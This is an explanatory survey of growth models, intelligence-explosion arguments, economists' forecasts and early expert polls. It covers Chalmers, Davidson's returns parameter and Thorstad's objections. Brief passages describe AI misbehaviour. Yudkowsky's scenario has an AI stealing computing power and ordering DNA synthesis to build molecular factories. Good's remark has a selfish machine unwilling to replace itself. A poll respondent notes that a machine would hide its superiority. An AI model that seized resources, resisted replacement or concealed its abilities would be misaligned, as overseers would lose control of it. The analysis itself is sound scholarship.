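Sandberg had read the literature very widely, though he did not poll anyone. He was sympathetic to the subject and complained that the word "singularity" leads people to assume a mathematical infinity and then dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. But he had no obvious reason to leave out anyone he found who expected infinite growth.

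Infinite growth is much more common in the models' equations than in what people believe will happen. Many of the models he reviewed reduce to the family of equations from the first section, in which knowledge, X, grows at a rate proportional to a power of itself. Any power above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. The main quantitative models divide as follows.

| Model | What drives the growth | Infinite at a date? |
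|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | Discoveries, until few remain to be made | No |
| Kurzweil | Knowledge, plus spending on computing that rises exponentially | No |
| Hanson's growth modes | A series of exponentials, each faster than the last | No |
| Taagepera | Population and technology, with limited resources | No, though growth is hyperbolic for a time |
| Kremer | More people make more inventions, which support more people | Yes |
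| Solomonoff | AI systems join the computer scientists who improve computers | Yes |
| Moravec | Computers produce the knowledge that speeds up computers | Yes, in many versions |

Small changes in a model's assumptions can determine whether it reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil assumes that spending on computing grows exponentially, regardless of how knowledge grows. Sandberg finds this odd, since a more knowledgeable society would presumably be richer and could spend more. He says Kurzweil's equations would also reach infinity if knowledge had any such effect on spending.

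Moravec's experiments with different equations are even more sensitive. Knowledge that grows at the rate X(1 + log X) follows the double exponential from the first section. If the rate is X(1 + (log X)²) instead, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite time. When both start from X = 1, the equation that ends in infinity gives slower growth until X reaches about 2.7. Nobody could tell from the early data which equation was true, so the choice has to come from theory or taste. Kurzweil preferred the double exponential partly because he doubted that knowledge could become infinite, but he also had a theoretical reason. He thinks the value of a network with n users is about n log n.

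Solomonoff's 1985 model comes closest to the modern idea of AI that improves AI. It starts when machines reach roughly human ability in computer science. People then spend money on AI, the machines join the research community, and the larger community shortens the doubling time of computing power per dollar. If that doubling time starts at four years, the model reaches infinity in less than five years with generous spending, in about eleven years with a tenth of that spending, and in a little over twenty with a hundredth.

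Some predictions of when growth will reach infinity are based on very little evidence. The astronomer Gerald Hawkins used five data points to produce an equation for "mindsteps", fundamental shifts in human thinking, whose dates get closer together as they approach 2053.

Economists have tended to rule out infinity from the start. Sandberg quotes two who accept a model of knowledge only if knowledge never becomes infinite at a finite date, and who therefore conclude that it must grow exponentially. He thinks this excludes too much. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and physicists take them as a sign that the theory stops applying there, but still use it elsewhere. A hyperbolic curve could likewise describe growth well for centuries and then fail. The physicist Didier Sornette, who fitted such curves to population, output and financial data, argued with his co-author that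 singularities "are not present in reality" but are a warning of an abrupt change of regime. He does believe that the present era of growth must end.

### Growth modes and world output

The economic versions start from the puzzle that world economic growth has sped up enormously over the last ten thousand years, yet output per person in the richest countries has grown at about the same percentage rate for 150 years.

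Michael Kremer's model explains the long acceleration. Suppose that each person has some chance of inventing something, and that new inventions build on old ones. If L is population and A is technology, then

dA/dt = BLA,

with B constant, so technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to population. Suppose also that any extra output goes into feeding more people, which leaves everybody at subsistence. Population can then grow only as fast as technology allows, and its own growth rate becomes proportional to its size. The result is dL/dt = cL², with c constant, which is practically von Foerster's equation with an economic reason behind it. Kremer checked this against history and found that population had indeed grown faster when it was larger.

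The loop breaks when higher incomes no longer lead families to have more children. If L stays constant, the equation for technology gives exponential growth. Tom Davidson gives roughly this explanation in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) for why growth accelerated in the ancient past but has been steady in modern times. If extra output could buy more AI workers and researchers, as it once fed more people, the loop would start again.

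Sandberg describes how the economist Robin Hanson instead fitted about two million years of world output with three exponential modes, which match the eras of hunting, farming and industry. The economy doubled every 224,000 years in the first, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. A sum of exponentials fitted the data better than a hyperbola did. Within each mode the growth rate is roughly constant, and then a new technology moves the economy to a much faster mode in less time than the economy previously took to double.

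Hanson suggested that another growth mode might begin this century. The last two jumps shortened the doubling time by factors of about 250 and 140, so a third jump of similar size would give a world economy that doubles every nine to sixteen days. Even at that rate, output would remain finite at every date. The projection rests on only two earlier jumps, and Hanson's data for the hunting era are necessarily guesses.

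Hanson reached a milder estimate by modelling an economy in which machines become cheap enough to replace human workers instead of just helping them. In this model the economy doubles in months, after a transition that might take a few years. Growth is this fast partly because he assumes that computer technology improves faster than other technology, and partly because factories can make new machines on demand, while people take years to grow up. He did not assume that faster economic growth would speed up technological progress. So one can expect explosive economic growth without expecting an intelligence explosion, and Hanson has argued that a single self-improving AI is unlikely to set off such growth alone.

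David Roodman returned to the hyperbola in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He worked for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder that wanted to know what many millennia of growth might imply about the future. He added random shocks to the curve, so his model gives a range of possible dates, while von Foerster's gave only one. One commenter understood the paper to conclude that "infinite explosion will occur before 2047 with 50% probability".

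Roodman's fitted model gives infinite output in 2047, but he did not adopt that as his forecast. Quoting it as his prediction repeats the mistake people made with von Foerster. According to a summary of the article, Roodman considers the infinities unrealistic and interprets them as a sign that the human system is unstable. He closes by allowing that the future could bring an implosion, through environmental damage or "an AI dystopia", and concludes only that the range of possible futures is wide.

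The date also depends heavily on the assumed current growth rate, and hardly at all on ancient history. In Roodman's model the median date for the first year of 30% growth is 2043, but the model also implies faster growth around 2020 than the world economy actually had. When one analyst forced it to start from 2% growth in 2020, the median moved to about 2110 or later. Starting from 3.5%, roughly the average of the previous twenty years, gave about 2075.

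### Growth of 30% a year

Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, asked how likely explosive growth was by 2100. He defined it as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of the world economy, rather than as growth that reaches infinity. At 30% the economy doubles about every two years and eight months, compared with 23 years at the recent rate of about 3%.

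He gave a probability of at least 10% that advanced AI would drive growth of this kind during the century. He also gave at least 25% to growth slowing by 2100 until the world economy doubles only every fifty years or so. Both figures are minimums and leave a wide range open, but he was clearly not convinced that an explosion is coming.

His colleague Ajeya Cotra was much more confident. She defined transformative AI as AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year, and Open Philanthropy reports that she thought it about 50% likely by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Her threshold is a little lower than Davidson's, which explains some of the difference but probably not most of it. Davidson had previously used comparisons with older technologies to estimate only about a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100. Since two people in the same small organisation disagreed this much on nearly the same question,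 neither view represents the opinion of "the AI safety community".

The claim of 30% annual growth also differs from the strong version defined in the first section. AI could far surpass human ability within two years while the economy responded slowly, because people would still have to build factories and power stations and change laws. Someone who thinks 30% growth is absurd may therefore still accept a rapid intelligence explosion.

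### Slowing growth and the views of economists

World economic growth, like population growth, seems to have peaked. It averaged more than 5% a year in the 1960s and about 3% in the 2010s. This is evidence against the view that the world is still on a hyperbolic curve, because on such a curve the rate should have kept rising. Sceptics add that growth fell even though computers became vastly better than people at arithmetic, storage and many other tasks during the same decades.

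The slowdown is weaker evidence against Hanson and Davidson. Hanson expects roughly steady growth within a mode, so he can infer little from a flat or declining rate about when the next mode will start. Davidson's explanation already includes the broken link between output and population. Both would also say that the computers of the last sixty years mostly helped workers, and that growth should change only when machines can replace workers across most jobs. That answer is reasonable, but it means their expectations can't be tested directly against the past.

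The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, growth takes off if information and computing can easily substitute for ordinary inputs such as labour. If that were happening, spending should shift towards information goods as they get cheaper, productivity growth should pick up, and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate the current generation of AI, so they are better evidence about the preceding decades than about the 2030s.

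In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used economic theory to examine whether widespread automation could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. They considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but thought nobody could yet justify high confidence in it.

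Economists who forecast long-run growth have usually given far lower numbers. In 2018 Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and Nordhaus published projections based on a survey of growth experts and a statistical model. Their median for the growth of world output per person between 2010 and 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of the spread) of 1.1 percentage points. They presented this as unusually uncertain for such a forecast, but growth of 30% a year is still far outside the range. The survey predates ChatGPT and did not ask specifically about AI, so economists may have changed their minds since.

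The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent opinions, collected in April and May 2026 from a panel of economists, AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers. The panellists estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8, as a technology of the century, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, these experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave almost the same answers.

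Both groups gave higher answers than in the summer of 2025. Among the experts who answered both times, the share who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Electricity transformed the economy over several decades without pushing world growth anywhere near 30% a year, so most of these experts can expect AI to have a large effect without expecting explosive growth by 2040.

The 35% that the experts gave to levels 9 and 10 together is an average of probabilities, so it doesn't show how many panellists expect such an effect. And because the scale ranks technologies by their overall effect on society, a panellist could put AI beside agriculture for its effect on work, war or human relationships and still expect the economy to grow by 4% a year in 2040.

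## The intelligence explosion and its weaker and stronger versions

Unlike explosive economic growth, the intelligence explosion that Good described needs only a machine that is good at designing machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the argument in two sentences, which come to this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
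2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, but an explosion also requires each machine to actually build its successor. Good (1962) had already noticed that a selfish machine "might not wish to replace itself", and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. The improvements must also stay large from one machine to the next. Good doesn't explain in this passage why they would, or estimate how long the process would take.

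His argument also starts with a machine that already far surpasses every human, whereas the strong version is about how machines get from roughly human level to far beyond it. To support the strong version, the same reasoning has to work for machines only slightly better than the people who built them.

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and Good first described the explosion in 1959, according to Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In quotations collected at organism.earth, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He also called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, on the condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this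 condition, but flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post about the paper, quotes it.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing steps. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

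1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention.

Chalmers defends the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that engineers could eventually emulate, and that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, people should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method that they can easily improve, such as a learning algorithm, a better AI should follow soon. But improving some methods doesn't lead to greater intelligence. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children more intelligent, and neither does copying a brain more exactly make it more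 intelligent.

The third premise is Good's explosion. Chalmers supports it with the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail, the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, and intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it began. He thought such diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he found the thesis plausible and pointed out that it doesn't have to hold forever, since a hundred or so generations would be plenty.

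In this argument, Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps, but chose the more cautious wording. A reader can therefore accept every premise and still reject the strong version. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it by 2100 at over one-half. He thought there was a reasonable case for an explosion, and that if anything stopped it, the most likely cause would be people or machines choosing not to continue.

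Chalmers also showed that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires an ability, such as programming, that helps machines create more of the same ability, and other abilities must increase along with it. He considered it an open question whether they would. Programming skill could grow explosively while skill at biology or diplomacy rose much less. Someone who expects this accepts a kind of intelligence explosion, but doesn't clearly accept that AI will go "far beyond" human level in general.

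### From faster research to the strong version

Beyond the belief that AI will speed up AI research, the strong version also assumes that the returns stay high over many generations, that each generation arrives quickly, and that every essential step can be sped up.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, warns that even if AI gets better at making improvements over a few generations, progress may not keep accelerating, and that a larger gain in one generation may not make the next generation arrive sooner.

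The delay between generations matters as much as the size of the gains. With Chalmers's 10% steps, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, which is more than twelve years if each generation takes three months. To reach it in two years, each generation would have to take about fifteen days. If generations still took three months, there would be time for only eight, and each would have to be 78% better than the last.

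*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives an example from physics, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean it as an argument by analogy. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because the reaction couldn't sustain itself without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times faster for the same return per neutron.

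Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time needed to go once around the loop, and thinks modellers have neglected it. He shows that if generation time can't fall below some fixed minimum, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, no matter how quickly the gains grow. Such a minimum would rule out a literal singularity, but a few very large steps could still produce the strong version.

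Some early arguments derived short delays from faster chips. In 1996 Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once AI systems do the work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the systems run twice as fast, the one after that takes six months, and so on until speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since a machine could get faster without getting smarter. Yudkowsky has since marked his 1996 article obsolete. Even on his schedule, the machines are only twice as fast after two years, so it isn't clear that the argument would have supported the strong version as defined here.

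### The returns condition

Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought have made the premise about returns precise enough to measure. If AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so the next doubling takes more work. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is larger.

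Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* uses cumulative effort because technology builds on all the work so far, and a workforce that doubles overnight doesn't double the level of technology by morning. To double efficiency once, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. The workforce is also twice as large, so the time required changes by a factor of

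2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 2, the factor is about 0.71, so each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and any number of doublings fits into a finite time. If r is 1, extra difficulty and extra workers cancel out, and every doubling takes equally long. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last and progress fades. (This r is not the exponent in the equation dA/dt = kA^r from the first section, although 1 is the dividing line for both.)

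How long this takes depends on how long the first doubling takes. Suppose that is six months. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that software could improve by a factor of about ten trillion, or 43 doublings, before reaching physical limits. They measure this in effective compute, which counts better software as though it were extra hardware. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or ten doublings, has brought a jump in ability about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

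| r | Each doubling takes | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 43 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% as long as the last | 1.65 years | 1.71 years |
| 1.2 | 89% as long | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 1 | as long | 5 years | 21.5 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 512 years | over 4 trillion years |

An r above 1 doesn't settle whether the strong version is true, though people often treat it as the intelligence explosion itself. At r = 1.2, progress accelerates, but after three years AI has made only one jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Progress could also be fast without accelerating, because automation might bring a large immediate speed-up. If the first doubling took two weeks and r were exactly 1, AI would get through all 43 doublings in about twenty months. Davidson and his co-authors count this as an explosion too.

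The top row also doesn't account for delays. At r = 2, the tenth doubling takes eight days, but training a new leading model takes about three months, so developers would have to get most of their improvements from methods that don't require a new training run.

Researchers have only rough estimates of r. Davidson and colleagues report estimates by the research group Epoch AI that run from 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of AI, and one by Davidson and Tom Houlden of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the one before, and at 3.6 it takes about 60% as long, so this range includes both rapidly slowing and rapidly accelerating progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites newer central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*,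 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence and describes the data and models in previous empirical work as flawed.

Good was also describing something different from what r measures. A model in which software gets more efficient describes a growing number of AI researchers of the same quality. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would. But he thinks nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) partly models one. In its model, better technology lets a given amount of computing do more research and also shrinks the share of research tasks that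 only humans can do. That share never reaches zero, so the model drops the usual assumption of full automation.

### Software, chips and factories

The scenario so far assumes that the chips stay fixed, but AI could also help design better chips, and eventually robots could build more of them. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three types of explosion by how many of these activities each requires.

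| Type | What AI has to automate | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, data and training | About three months, to train a model | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Chip design as well | Many months, to bring new technology into factories and print enough chips | About 75% |
| Full-stack | Mining, factory building and chip production as well | Years, to build factories | About 90% |

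The chance rises down the table because each type adds a feedback loop to the ones above it. Robots that can build any kind of factory can also build robots, so doubling the number of robots would double the rate at which they build more. If they also improved their own design even slightly, growth would accelerate.

Davidson and his co-authors expect an AI-technology explosion to be less sudden than a software explosion, even though adding chip design can only make progress faster. This is because AI will probably automate software research first. If better software alone were enough to cause an explosion, it would happen before chip design mattered much. An explosion would depend on better chips only if the software feedback loop were too weak to cause one by itself.

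These percentages don't measure belief in the strong version. They are conditional on AI having completely taken over the work, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. They also include any acceleration, however slight. The three authors are most confident that a full-stack explosion would accelerate, but it is the least likely to fit into two years because it has to wait for new chip factories. Only the 50% for software bears closely on the strong version, and even there acceleration could be too gradual to qualify.

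### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

In 2013 Yudkowsky described three scenarios, which differ in how much cognitive work an AI gets back when it invests such work in improving itself. In the "intelligence fizzle" the returns shrink so quickly that even millions of artificial geniuses would achieve little more than one would. In the "intelligence combustion" AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In the "intelligence explosion" one AI quickly gets back much more than it invests.

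He argued for the last. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he inferred that gains in intelligence don't become drastically harder to find. People have also made all their discoveries without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make equivalent changes to itself. In his scenario the AI rewrites its software or buys or steals more computing power, becomes clever enough to design proteins, and emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver in seventy-two hours. It uses the results to build molecular factories, and then much faster processors. The change is sudden and local, meaning that a single system produces most of it.

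He gives no number of years, but this is clearly the strong version in spirit. He has since changed his mind about the mechanism, according to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers. He now thinks that humans improving AI in the ordinary way may produce big enough leaps to make self-improvement unnecessary. Taken literally, that prediction falls outside the strong version, which requires self-improvement to cause the change. Nate Soares's "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities quickly spread to many new fields, doesn't require self-improvement either. Both men expect sudden change, so a critic of that idea can fairly cite them, but an argument that self-improvement will stall doesn't answer them.

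Yudkowsky attributed the combustion scenario roughly to Robin Hanson, though he noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed this was a fair representation. In this view no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of progress in computer science, so AI improves mainly because the whole world economy is working on it. The first AI systems are expensive and do little of the economy's thinking, but their share rises as they get cheaper. Yudkowsky was summarizing an opponent, which makes him a poor source for Hanson's beliefs, but his summary fits Hanson's own economic models, in which machines that replace workers raise growth across the economy. They argued the matter at length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

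"Gradual" is relative here, since Hanson's machine economy doubles in a year or less. AISafety.info says that both men expect very fast change eventually. They disagree about whether it starts suddenly and in one place. So Hanson is a poor example of a sceptic about fast growth, but he doesn't assert the strong version either.

The labels can be misleading. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicted a "slow takeoff", yet AISafety.info reports that he considers an intelligence explosion "very likely". By "slow" he meant continuous. AI would improve without a sudden leap at the start, but along a hyperbolic curve that eventually becomes extremely steep. Whether he is classed as a doubter or a believer therefore depends on whether one counts supporters of a "slow takeoff" or people who expect an explosion. This evidence isn't enough to say he holds the strong version, because it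 is a two-word quotation in someone else's summary, with no date or length of time attached.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to specifying a speed. According to Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days and a moderate one as lasting months or years, and argues that one or the other is highly likely. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, has grown a thousandfold by the end of the eighteenth month, and then goes to infinity. That model falls well within the two-year limit, but his general claim may not, because a moderate takeoff can last for years.

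### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he rejects the claim that self-improving machines would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks it "should be uncontroversial" that this claim is false, and that people who make such an extraordinary prediction should provide extraordinary evidence. But he also says that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the hypothesis.

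Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easily fooled fish in the shallows are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at the usual pace between 1971 and 2014 only because companies added more people and money, while the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad says the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

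The returns condition already accounts for falling research productivity. Chip performance doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or about 21 times. If research productivity fell eighteen-fold, keeping up that pace took about eighteen times the effort, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of performance. Davidson and colleagues also give a figure of about five for computing power per dollar, though they expect it to be lower if one counts only the thinking and not the equipment. Thorstad's example of declining productivity therefore comes from a field where r seems to have been far above 1. Falling productivity doesn't prevent acceleration if the workforce grows quickly enough, and AI that improves its own efficiency would enlarge its workforce with each improvement.

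Thorstad has a better argument against assuming that r will stay high. Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by pointing out that the modest difference between Turing and an average human made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but could not have designed what he did. A similar objection applies to every estimate of r, because they all come from past data and an explosion requires r to stay above 1 through dozens of doublings that nobody has seen. Davidson and his colleagues accept that progress must eventually meet physical limits, but they estimate that those limits are far away.

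Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has usually brought at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess, weather prediction and protein folding. If intelligence had grown as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent since 1972, which he doubts anyone believes. This is a fair warning against treating a thousandfold gain in efficiency as a thousandfold gain in intelligence, but Davidson and colleagues instead treat each thousandfold gain in efficiency as one more jump of the same size. They say that progress accelerates only if each jump takes less time than the last. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, the first jump would take about three years, the second a year and the third less than four months.

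The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If the steps that take nine-tenths of a process's time become arbitrarily fast and the rest can't change, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. An explosion in Thorstad's sense would require removing every major bottleneck, and he doesn't believe that mining, power generation and the construction of chip plants could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

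They wouldn't need to in a software explosion, which uses the chips that already exist. The objection is much stronger against a sudden full-stack explosion, but Davidson and his co-authors already expect that type to be slow. The ceiling of ten also rises if AI takes over more of the work, reaching a hundred at 99%. Yudkowsky adds that an intelligent system would look for a way around whatever was holding it up, unlike uranium bricks, which don't push out the rod that slows their reaction.

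But a software explosion has its own bottlenecks, including long training runs and the computing power needed for experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and say direct evidence on time-consuming steps such as training is lacking. Two people could agree that r is 1.5 and still disagree about the strong version if one of them thinks AI researchers, however many there are, will spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

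## Early polls and interviews of futurists and AI specialists

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take computers to reach adult human intelligence, and the most common answer was more than fifty years. He also asked about the risk of machines taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered considered the risk negligible, and most of the others considered it substantial. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports these figures and the results of several later polls.

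The polls and interviews of the next four decades show how far opinions differed when the subject was still obscure. They all predate ChatGPT, so they are not evidence of what people believe in 2026. A few also covered how fast AI would move past human level, which matters more for the strong version than when AI would reach that level.

### Transhumanists and singularitarians

Even transhumanists disagree about singularitarianism, the movement built around the expectation of a singularity. In 2013 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank for left-leaning transhumanists, surveyed its audience and received more than 400 replies. James Hughes (2013) reported in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* that a third of the transhumanists who replied were hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism. Of all the respondents, almost half supported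 both movements to some extent, a quarter supported only transhumanism, and about a third supported neither.

Singularitarians did not agree on a forecast either. Only 52% of them agreed with the statement most closely tied to support for the movement, "Emerging technologies will cause an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2050", compared with 31% of everyone else. Hughes could not tell exactly what supporters meant by the singularity. On these figures, about a quarter of all respondents both supported singularitarianism and expected such a change by 2050. Even they may not have held the strong version, because the statement covers any technology and does not mention AI improving itself.

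Belief in limitless progress was more common than belief in a sudden leap, which the survey did not show to be a majority view. About half of the respondents called themselves technoprogressives, which roughly means they want new technology and public policy that makes it safe and shares its benefits. Of these, 75% agreed that human progress is limitless "through science and reason", as did 57% of the other respondents.

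People chose whether to answer, and Hughes wrote that his institute tended to think sudden take-off scenarios were overestimated, so its audience may have been more doubtful of such scenarios than other transhumanists.

IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* reports a much lower figure from an earlier poll of IEET readers, with only 6% agreeing that a singularity was "certain to occur before the middle of this century". This is not the share of readers who agreed, because the polling software counted the votes for each statement relative to the votes for all the others. The word "certain" would also have put off anyone who considered a singularity only very likely.

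### IEEE Spectrum's special issue

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted an issue to the singularity and asked well-known technologists and scholars for their views. Five of ten respondents in the special report rejected the idea or thought it very remote. They were the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, Steven Pinker, the Palm founder Jeff Hawkins, the chip executive T. J. Rodgers and the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. Many forecasts of the singularity extend Moore's law, but Moore was sceptical, though he admitted he didn't know why. John Casti, who builds computer simulations of human systems, the Microsoft researcher Gordon Bell and the social entrepreneur Jim Fruchterman gave the idea some support. The investors Eric Hahn and Esther Dyson did not clearly take a side.

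The editors chose prominent people, so this count does not show how common each opinion was in any profession, but it adds to the list of technology industry leaders who openly rejected the idea.

The ten people also answered different questions. Casti thought the idea was sound and questioned only the time frame. Fruchterman found it plausible that there would be "a major shift in the rate of technology change", which is closer to accelerating change than to an intelligence explosion. Hofstadter thought a singularity might happen someday, though probably not in the next couple of centuries.

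Hawkins came closest to addressing the strong version. He said that a singularity in which intelligent machines design other intelligent machines, and so become extremely intelligent in a short time, "will never happen". He argued that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, and that runaway growth would hit resource limits. But he expected people to build machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps quickly, so he would have counted as a believer in a poll only about whether AI would surpass people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote an article for the issue, also expected truly intelligent machines, but thought they would improve gradually over many generations, making the singularity "a period, not an event".

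Paul Wallich's chart for IEEE Spectrum, *Who's who in the singularity* (2008), used colours to show what people believed. It marked Nick Bostrom green, for a "true believer" who thinks the singularity will happen within thirty years. Bostrom objected that the chart also quoted him, correctly, as giving superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033. The two are just about compatible, because his probability could have passed 50% between 2033 and 2038. Still, "true believer" is an odd label for someone who thought superintelligence would probably not arrive by 2033. Bostrom also said he did not endorse the statement that the chart presented as his "central argument".

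### Polls at conferences

In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a Washington conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported that most of them expected human-level AI within the coming decades. Their median date for AI having an even chance of passing the Turing test was 2040, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

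Three years earlier, the organisers of a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research had asked participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said in more than fifty years and another 41% said never. The Dartmouth question described a harder task than passing the Turing test, which explains some of the difference. Much of the rest is probably because people who go to an AGI conference tend to think that AGI is achievable.

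The futurist Bruce Klein received 888 replies to an online poll in 2007, but this larger sample has the same problem. AI Impacts notes that the replies came from "friends" of an unspecified kind.

Baum and the Goertzels also asked when AI would become superhuman. Respondents agreed that this would happen at the same time as, or after, AI passed the Turing test, matched a third-grade pupil and did Nobel-quality science (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*). These answers don't show whether respondents believed in an intelligence explosion. Someone who gave the same date for passing the Turing test and becoming superhuman might have expected very fast self-improvement, or thought that a machine able to pass the test would already be superhuman in other ways. One respondent pointed out that such a machine would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities"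 to pass as a person.

Most respondents doubted that an extra $100 billion a year for research would help much (a typing error made it $1 billion on some forms). Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated and capable people. If so, a huge number of automated researchers of ordinary ability might not achieve much either, although Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion could start that way.

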